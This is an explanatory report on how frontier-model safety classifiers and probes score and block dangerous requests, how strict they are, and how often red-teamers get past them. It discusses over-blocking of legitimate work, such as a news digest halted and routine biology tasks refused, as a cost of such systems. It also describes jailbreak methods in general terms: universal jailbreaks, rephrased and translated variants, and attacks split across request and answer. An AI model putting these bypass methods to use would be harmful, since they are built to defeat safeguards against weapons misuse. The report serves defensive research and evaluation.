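# Safety classifiers on frontier AI models: how they work, what they miss, and how strict they should be

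## What is a safety classifier, and what two mistakes can it make?

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores an AI model's requests and answers for danger and can block either. It is usually a smaller language model, and it works separately from the main model's own judgement. AI companies use classifiers mainly to keep their strongest models from helping someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

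The practice is widespread. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard among the examples. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published the most detail, and its current products show how much can depend on this one component. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as having identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

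### Why a model trained to refuse still needs one

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, by showing them examples of good refusals or rewarding them for refusing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, so a model that refuses a plain request may comply when someone words the same request differently. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what its safeguards should have stopped.

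Early in 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the model alone blocked 14% of them, while the system with classifiers blocked over 95%. That model is old and the test set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% figure is a poor guide to how often a current model refuses an ordinary dangerous request. But the problem persists in newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, despite its capability, gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

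Developers filter some dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, but the material about pathogens that could help an attacker also helps people design vaccines. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all the dangerous knowledge would severely degrade the model for science, medicine and security work.

A developer can replace a classifier without retraining the model it guards, and sometimes has to do so quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such case. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By June 30 the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The new classifier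 also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than the old one.

No developer relies on classifiers alone. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI described a similar set of safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity in progress.

### The path of a request

The basic layout comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's system. An input classifier checks the request, the model writes an answer, and an output classifier checks the answer.

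Suppose a student asks for help with high-school chemistry. The input classifier gives the request a low score, so the model receives it. As the model writes, the output classifier rescores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word). The scores stay low, and the student gets an ordinary reply without noticing the checks.

Suppose someone wants help purifying a restricted chemical. If the request is explicit, the input classifier gives it a high score and the model never answers it. If the wording is innocent enough to get through, the model may still refuse because of its training. If the model does answer, the output classifier scores the answer as it appears, and the system cuts it off if the score climbs too high. The system therefore has three chances to stop a dangerous exchange, but they are not independent, because a determined attacker will look for one prompt that gets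 past all of them.

Later systems keep this order but change the parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate input and output classifiers with a single one that checks the request first and then reads the answer together with it, because an answer can look harmless without the question. SC Media reported that Fable 5 screens in two stages. The first looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working on a text, and the second applies a classifier. (A small classifier that reads activations is called a *probe*.) According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a file, a web search result or a stored memory can trigger a block, as well as the user's own words.

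What the user sees after a block depends on the product. On the Fable models, up to and including Fable 5.2, most blocked requests are answered by a less capable model, called a *fallback*. Biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice that the model has switched. Someone whose harmless question is blocked then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

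### Two ways to be wrong

A classifier's raw output is a *score*, a number that rises with the apparent danger of the text. The developer picks a *threshold*, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Since the exchange is in fact either dangerous or harmless, and the system either blocks it or lets it through, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Score above threshold: blocked | Score below threshold: let through |
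|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous exchange** | Correct block | Miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless exchange** | False block (false positive) | Correct pass |

The *miss rate* is the number of misses divided by the number of dangerous exchanges. The *false-block rate* is the number of false blocks divided by the number of harmless exchanges. Because the two rates have different denominators, comparing them directly can mislead. If a service handles a million harmless exchanges and a hundred dangerous ones, a rate of 1% for both means 10,000 false blocks and one miss.

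Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly technology digest for the publisher O'Reilly, ran into a false block in the summer of 2026. An automated Claude task had been collecting articles from a dozen well-known technology sites every day for a couple of months. Then it stopped with a warning about cybersecurity. The apparent trigger was the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in Claude's own description of one of the sites.

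Developers hear about false blocks from their customers, as when Loukides complained in print. They have to look for misses themselves, because a person who gets dangerous help from a model has every reason to keep quiet about it.

Developers do not always count the same things as "false positives". In its posts about Fable 5, including *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic counts very low-risk requests that it chose to block as a precaution. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses the classifier is "not intended to block", which excludes those deliberate blocks. In this report, a false block is any harmless exchange that the classifier stops, whether or not the developer meant it to.

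### Moving the threshold

The classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and the system blocks every request that scores above a threshold. On a typical day, harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. Most harmless requests score low and most dangerous ones score high, but some of their scores overlap in the middle. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Because of the overlap, no threshold can block every dangerous request without also blocking some harmless ones.

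Some invented numbers show how the exchange goes:

| Threshold | Misses, of 100 dangerous requests | False blocks, of 10,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 20 more dangerous requests and blocks 90 more harmless ones, or 4.5 false blocks for each miss avoided. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only 8 more dangerous requests, which are harder to detect, and adds more than a hundred false blocks for each one.

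The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar engineering) shows this trade-off at every possible threshold. Its horizontal axis is the false-block rate, and its vertical axis is the share of dangerous exchanges caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The curve for the invented classifier above passes through 0.1% and 70%, then 1% and 90%, then 10% and 98%. At the bottom left the system blocks nothing, at the top right it blocks everything, and a perfect classifier would reach the top left corner. Loukides concludes that only rejecting everything guarantees that nothing dangerous gets through. That is about right here, because people work at making dangerous requests score as low as harmless ones, though it would be too strong for a task where the two groups' scores are far apart.

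A developer can also build a better classifier, one that separates harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately and so can reduce both kinds of mistake. From outside, it is hard to tell this from a change in threshold, which reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier under more detailed rules and reported far fewer fallbacks, which it attributed to better separation of harmless questions from risky ones. But Anthropic gave a number only for the fallbacks. It said the new version would still generally catch harmful material but gave no figure for misses, so a reader cannot work out how much of the improvement came without more misses.

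Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their test classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. This method fixes the refusal rate on that sample and accepts whatever miss rate results. Anthropic, by contrast, says it deliberately blocks a range of probably harmless requests to Fable 5 so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This range is called the *safety margin*, and at Fable 5's launch it was much larger than for any earlier model.

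### What a miss can cost

The heaps overlap partly because classifiers are imperfect, and partly because much of the subject matter is *dual use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, a company's own staff and an attacker may both want to scan the same program for weak points. Anthropic wrote in a July 2026 post on its cyber safeguards that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text often doesn't include that information, and then even a classifier that read the text perfectly could not tell the two requests apart.

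Misses also differ widely in how much they help someone do harm. *Uplift* is what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond the tools that person already has. It depends on when the model gives an answer as much as on what the answer contains. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real software flaw. In December 2021, the uplift would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same answer would add nothing, because every scanner detects it.

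A single leaked answer may not take an amateur far either. Sharma and colleagues argue that significant uplift requires help that is specific and detailed, covers the great majority of the questions along the way, and is reliable, since a non-expert cannot check it. Their chief worry is therefore the *universal jailbreak*, one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Once somebody has found such a technique, it can cause many misses together, so a classifier with a tiny average miss rate can still fail on every step of a project.

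Computer engineers borrowed the last term, *blast radius*, from explosives. It means how much damage a failure could cause, taking into account the size of the damage, how far it spreads and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a website's owner can repair a defaced page from a backup, but nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered epidemic.

Anthropic appealed to this kind of difference when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false blocks but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Loukides, whose news digest stopped working, thinks developers now have the balance between risk and usefulness clearly wrong. An ROC curve can't settle the dispute because it shows the possible trade-offs between the two mistakes, but not how much harm each one does. How many misses are acceptable, and should the answer depend on what a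 miss could cause?

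## How do the classifiers decide what to block?

A classifier learns to score requests and answers from examples labeled harmful or harmless. Real requests for help with a chemical weapon are rare, so Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the examples from a *constitution*, a written list of what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's later classifiers are trained the same way, though the company has changed how it runs them.

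### The written rules

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons. Its harmful part deals with obtaining, making and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading suppliers' and exporters' checks. The harmless part is far longer and lists dozens of ordinary subjects, such as cleaning products, fireworks and the ozone layer. It also lists purifying natural gas and scaling up farm production, presumably because those phrases resemble entries in the harmful part.

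The harmless half also includes counterfeiting money and writing ransomware, because this classifier looks only for chemical weapons. The model's own training has to deal with these and other harms.

Training on examples from the list of permitted subjects reduced misses as well as false blocks. The researchers trained classifiers with and without these examples, and including them improved robustness to attack by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that cannot distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives high scores to both. The developer then has to raise the threshold to keep false blocks down, which lets more dangerous requests through.

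The researchers also used the list to reduce false blocks. In early experiments, when a version of the classifier blocked too much material on a harmless subject, they added that subject to the list and retrained the classifier, which then blocked less harmless material.

### From rules to examples

In Anthropic's example, the classifier should allow a recipe for mustard and block one for mustard gas. A version of Claude with no refusal training writes many requests under each heading, then answers them. Another model removes any cases where the first one still refused.

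The developers then translate the examples into other languages, rephrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Each variant keeps the original's label, since translating a mustard recipe into French doesn't make it harmful. A classifier trained only on plain English examples could learn to recognise particular wordings and miss the same request phrased differently. Adding more kinds of variant generally improved the classifiers, as did more training data or a larger model. Sharma and colleagues also mixed in ordinary harmless requests, which they got from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

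Some plausible ideas made the classifiers worse. For an earlier prototype, the researchers had a model invent new attacks and added these to the training data, which helped. They left such material out for the chemical-weapons classifier because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden subjects, which made the two harder to tell apart. Classifiers also did worse when built from a finished chat model than from a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A chat model has already learned a broad idea of harm, under which any talk of explosives may count, while the constitution defines harm more narrowly.

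A weakness of this method is that the classifier learns mostly from requests a model generated, which may differ from what people actually ask. Cunningham and colleagues list training data that more closely resembles real traffic as a future improvement.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The input classifier receives the whole request inside a fixed set of instructions that ends with an unfinished verdict. Its score is the probability it assigns to "harmful" as the next word.

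The output classifier has less information, because it scores the answer while the model is still writing it. Each score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimates at four successive points are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.62, and the threshold is 0.5, the system stops the answer at the fourth.

Training a classifier to do this is awkward, because each example has one label for the whole answer while the classifier makes a prediction at every token. Call the estimate after token *t* p(t). The simplest approach is to penalise every p(t) that disagrees with the label. In use, though, the system cannot take back a block, so what counts is the highest estimate so far:

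m(t) = the maximum of p(1), p(2), …, p(t)

Training on m(t) alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the single highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues trained on a blend of the two:

(1 − ω) · p(t) + ω · m(t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, so the classifier learns from every token at first and later from the quantity used to decide whether to block.

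The user has already seen the beginning of an answer by the time the system stops it. To measure how much leaks this way, the researchers took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and cut off the blocked ones where the output classifier would have stopped them. A language model then judged what was left and found harmful material in 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of the attempts.

### What the first system cost

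On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 real conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the compute cost from Anthropic's prices and the length of 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. The classifiers are smaller and cheaper than the model they guard, but they have to process all of these tokens too, so the cost adds up. Nearly all of the text they process is harmless. A developer who could skip most of this processing would save most of the money.

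### Judging the answer together with the request

Before turning to saving money, Constitutional Classifiers++ addresses a weakness found in further testing, which was that in some attacks neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used the single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, which they call an *exchange classifier*. The existing input classifier could do this job without special training.

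Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often in the new arrangement as in the old pair of classifiers. But the new arrangement needed 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, an arrangement known as a *cascade*. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the large one. It passed on about 10% of the traffic, and it takes about a third as much compute to run as the large one. If running the large classifier on everything would take 100 units of compute, the cascade takes about 43, with 33 for the small classifier and 10 for the large one.

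### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

Anthropic explains that when the first stage flags an exchange, the system checks it again without the user seeing. In the final version of the system, the first stage sends about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges to the second check, and the system refuses about 5. If the first stage could block exchanges by itself, about 545 more would be refused. The developer pays for the second check to avoid those refusals.

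The developer can therefore set the first threshold much lower than users would put up with in a classifier that blocks. The threshold needs to be low because the second stage only checks what the first flags. If the first stage flags 99 out of 100 dangerous exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the system stops about 94. If the first stage flags only 80, the system stops 76, and even a perfect second stage could not stop more than 80. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their two-classifier cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks from their internal tests.

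False alarms in the first stage still cost money. The cost of checking an average exchange is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of traffic that goes on to the second. In the cascade above, c₁ is a third of c₂ and e is 10%, so the cost is about 0.43 · c₂. If e rose to 50%, the cost would be 0.83 · c₂ and most of the saving would be gone.

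By the same formula, the first check accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it ran on everything, so it is the next place to reduce compute.

### Probes

A probe makes the first check almost free. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, and the probe only has to multiply them by a set of learned weights and add up the results:

p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

Here a(t) stands for the activations at token *t*, and training sets the values of w and b. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe covering all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

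Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. First, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger it. Second, they gave the most weight to the places where the probe's score is high, and hardly any to harmless-looking beginnings. They did this because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same few sentences, and a probe trained to predict the final label from those sentences would score them at 50%.

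On a fixed collection of jailbreaks, the probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The verdict on those depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Anthropic says this would add about 1% to Claude Opus 4's compute use.

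The paper's abstract exists in versions with different results. On the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues report a system that is 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier and refuses 0.036% of real traffic. In another version of the abstract, Cunningham and colleagues report 40 times cheaper and 0.05%. The full paper shows that these are two different systems:

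| System | Compute, relative to the older pair | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cascade of two classifiers reduces compute by a factor of 5.4, and the final system with the probe reduces it by a factor of 40. Both figures are relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the older pair, the final system reduces compute by a factor of about 29. A newer, more efficient large classifier would have reduced compute by a factor of three by itself, so the small classifier in front accounts for roughly a factor of two of the cascade's 5.4.

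Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older pair of classifiers on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%. Compared with that figure, the drop is about a third. This comparison is still rough, because the systems guarded different models at different times.

### When a technical term sets off the alarm

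Biologists and people who want to build biological weapons use many of the same words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes that score an answer as it appears often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so a sensitive term in a harmless discussion can trigger a false alarm. Earlier developers had put plenty of harmless specialist text into the training data, but the false alarms continued, so the researchers changed how the probe adds up its evidence.

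During training, the probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring stretches of text. If one stretch scores 0.9 because of a single alarming term and all the others score 0.1, the text scores 0.2, whereas a probe that used only the maximum would give it 0.9. Training also penalises scores that fluctuate within a text, but only in harmless examples. Evidence in harmful exchanges can be scattered, and applying the penalty there made detection worse.

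With the false-block rate held at 1%, the new probe caught 35.55% more dangerous exchanges than a strong earlier one. The earlier probe had scored 97.4% out of a possible 100% on the usual summary measure, the area under the ROC curve, but that measure covers every possible threshold, including many that would block far too much for any developer to use. On shorter conversations about other high-stakes subjects, He and colleagues improved on the earlier probe by at most about 1%, so the method seems to suit long, specialist exchanges best.

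### How Google, Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work

Google has probes in its Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They check only the request, not the answer. The main difficulty was handling long prompts. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a few dangerous lines hardly change the average. The probe they selected uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, and it missed 3%.

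He et al. criticise this kind of design for relying on isolated peaks, and Google's own results partly support this criticism. The selected probe flagged only 1.2% of harmless long prompts, while a cruder variant that relied on single tokens flagged 44%. Averaging over more text keeps a single word from counting for too much, but averaging over too much hides a short dangerous passage.

Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in using two thresholds for the probe's score. It lets a request through if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only if the score is in between. This saves compute, but a harmless request that scores above the upper threshold gets no second check. In tests, the cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins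 of uncertainty were wide.

"Fewer errors" here depends on how Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of error. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because attacks are rare and the team wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests. They counted a false alarm on a harmless question about security less than half as heavily as a miss. They also used these weights to choose the probe's threshold, so other weights could have led to a different threshold.

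Anthropic's Fable 5.1 screens for cyberattacks in two stages, as Fable 5 did. According to Anthropic, a probe flags traffic related to cybersecurity and passes it to a second classifier, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block. The developers built their dataset from a collection of forbidden exchanges, then added variants that imitate the jailbreaks they worry about most. Automated attackers supplied more examples over several rounds. Much of the dataset consists of long agentic tasks, because Anthropic considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse.

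In tests of cyber ability, these classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

OpenAI described a similar two-tier system for biology in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues quote its GPT-5 system card, which describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a second check that uses more compute follows. The first stage in Cunningham and colleagues' own system looks for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic.

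It should be easier to tell whether a text is about biology than whether its author wants a weapon, so a topic filter can probably keep its misses low. But it also sends every biology student's homework to the stage that uses more compute. The extra compute is manageable if biology makes up a small part of the traffic. Cybersecurity is harder to filter by topic because it overlaps with ordinary programming, which is one of the main uses of these models.

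### Do probes improve as models grow?

A developer has to train a new probe for every new model, and until recently could not tell beforehand how good it would be. To find a way to predict this, Wu and Wei (2026, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*) trained probes on 20 open models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples per probe. The six tasks included recognising harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, so a probe could not succeed just by spotting a suspicious subject.

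They measured a probe's error as the chance that it scores a random harmless example above a random harmful one. An error of 0.5 is guesswork, and 0 is perfect. With plenty of labels, the error E falls steadily as the number of parameters N, in billions, goes up:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For one family, Qwen2.5, and the task of telling true statements from false ones, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling of the model's size then multiplies the error by 0.86. With a limited number of labels, D, the error is higher:

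E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The constant B is about 3,400 in this case. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 0.144 with 10,000 labels and 0.103 with 100,000. No number of labels would bring it below 0.098. Doubling the model's size lowers that limit to about 0.084.

A probe uses the activations of the model it guards, so it should get better as that model gets larger, while needing almost no extra compute. Doubling the model's size cut the probe's error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in the Ministral-3 family. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

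These formulas help a developer decide how many labels to collect and which type of probe to train. They are less useful for predicting how many attacks the probe will miss in use, because the error they calculate is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. The earlier probe in the study by He and colleagues looked almost perfect by that same measure. Developers run their classifiers at false-block rates of a fraction of a percent, and they still have to measure the miss rate at that setting.

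## How often do dangerous requests get through?

Published failure rates for safety classifiers range from one attempt in about 200,000 to nine dangerous requests in ten. The classifiers differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from measuring different things. Some developers run a fixed set of dangerous requests through a classifier and count the misses. Others have people attack the whole system, and count how many succeed or how many hours they need to find a universal jailbreak. The same system can look almost perfect by one measure and weak by another.

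None of them gives the share of dangerous requests that get through in everyday use. To calculate that, a developer would have to know how many dangerous requests it receives, including those its classifiers miss.

### Misses on a fixed test set

In Anthropic's 2025 test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 4.4% got past the model with classifiers, compared with 86% for the model alone. The 4.4% means little by itself because it depends on the prompts Anthropic chose, and a set with a larger share of weak attacks would have given a lower figure.

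Cunningham and colleagues later tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about weapons. They left out every tester whose attempts had been used to train the classifiers, since a classifier should do better against techniques it was trained on. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the best version of the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they counted an attack as stopped even if the classifier reacted only after the model had produced some harmful text.

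A miss rate should be reported with a false-block rate, but many published figures lack one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on a classifier that anyone can download, gives both. Averaged over seven public test sets, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Anthropic's system had a refusal rate of only 0.05%, but comparing the two figures directly is unfair to HaloGuard. The public test sets contain many borderline cases and cover harms from toxic language to violent crime, while Anthropic measured refusals on ordinary traffic, with a classifier that screens only for certain weapons.

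HaloGuard's developers also examined the failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful. Correcting such labels could lower the miss rate a lot. If a classifier misses 95 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, its miss rate is 9.5%. If 60 of those 95 are really harmless, the rate falls to 35 out of 940, or 3.7%. But checking only the misses biases the correction in the classifier's favour, because any mislabelled harmless prompts it blocked still count as successes.

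At the other extreme, the classifiers on Fable 5.1 got the top score on Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests. This is reassuring about the kinds of harm Anthropic included, but a test with no failures left can't measure improvement in the next version. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the retrained Fable 5 classifier is narrower still, since it covers only one technique.

Classifiers perform worst on biology files. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from the biology software company LatchBio, tested six classifiers with public weights on 33 dangerous tasks, some of them disguised, and 40 routine research tasks. LatchBio pasted each task's genetic sequences and data tables into the request, ran every classifier three times and took the majority verdict.

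Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the dangerous tasks, the highest share, but it also refused 55% of the routine ones. Blocking 55% of all tasks at random would have caught about 55% of the dangerous ones. Nemotron caught 9%. Mistral's Shieldstral outputs a score, so LatchBio could try every threshold, but none worked because the classifier on average scored the routine tasks as more dangerous than the dangerous ones. At its strictest setting, Shieldstral caught 24% of the dangerous tasks and refused more than half of the routine ones.

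These percentages are imprecise because the test had only 33 dangerous tasks. Llama Guard blocked 25 of them (76%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 87%. LatchBio also concedes that some of the classifiers never trained on anything like these files. But these limitations don't easily explain the categories under which requests were blocked. Llama Guard applied its category that includes biological weapons 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to real threats. It blocked most of the threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the requests contained scripts and sequence files.

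None of this measures the classifiers that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google run on their own models. LatchBio had earlier tested those companies' services and xAI's, and found that they too tended to refuse routine biology tasks more often than tasks with a hidden danger. But because it tested from outside, it could not separate the classifiers' effects from those of other safeguards.

### What happens when people attack the system

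Fixed test sets don't include new attack methods, so developers also pay people to try to get past the classifiers. For its first trial, Anthropic gave 183 participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for one technique that would get detailed answers to all of them. After an estimated 3,000 hours over two months, nobody had found one. But the classifier was a prototype, set so strictly that it refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

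In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's technique was borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

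All 339 people in Anthropic's count passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out those who passed none. Only about 1% of the participants cleared all eight levels, which shows how much easier it was to get one forbidden answer than eight. The failure rate for the same week looks very different when measured by chat, since roughly one in 300,000 led to a universal jailbreak. That result sounds less rare when described as one universal jailbreak within a week from a few hundred volunteers.

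Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could have patched them. But a real attacker has more than a week and no reason to report what works.

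For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to get answers to eight questions, now covering biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
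|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate rests on a single event. If the system were no better than the older pair, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding one or none would then be

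e^(−3.7) · (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

A system exactly as good as the cascade would do this well about 48% of the time, so the figures can't really separate the final system from the cascade. The improvement over the older pair is likely but not certain. The calculation also treats all attempts as equal, but the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through the series, and a tester who sends a hundred small variations of one idea adds a hundred attempts to the denominator.

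The zeros in the last column depend on who was trying to break the system. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The most recent detailed results are for Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026 and has since been replaced by a newer version (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In Anthropic's cyberattack tests, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the guarded model for each task, and a program checks whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on these tests.

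Three outside companies also tested Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. It got none from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to request information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects, and got something useful on two of the dual-use ones.

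These are good results from fairly short tests. In the weapons trials, people who found a universal jailbreak for the older classifiers needed 27 hours on average, and many others searched and found none. A team with 74 hours could easily miss a working technique. Gray Swan's result of zero successes on 100 harmful subjects is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

People also disagree about what counts as getting through. Soon after Fable 5's release in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of the model. Cunningham and colleagues defined success for their own trials by fixing the number of questions and the level of detail in advance, but other limits would have given other counts. An answer that meets a threshold of half the detail, for instance, may still lack the part an amateur needs.

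### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks frontier AI systems with the companies' cooperation and measures how long its experts need to get past the safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a weakness that was already public. On the second, they needed over 7 hours and a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

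It also reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A result of "no universal jailbreak found" therefore depends on who did the testing. The bounty participants who failed to break a system and the government experts who succeeded were different groups, and they did not always have the same access.

Protection also varies by type of harm and by company. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on AISI's attacks, described one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. Davies attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company has put into defending a subject. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how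 well it resisted attack, so a developer can't count on the next model being harder to break just because it is more capable.

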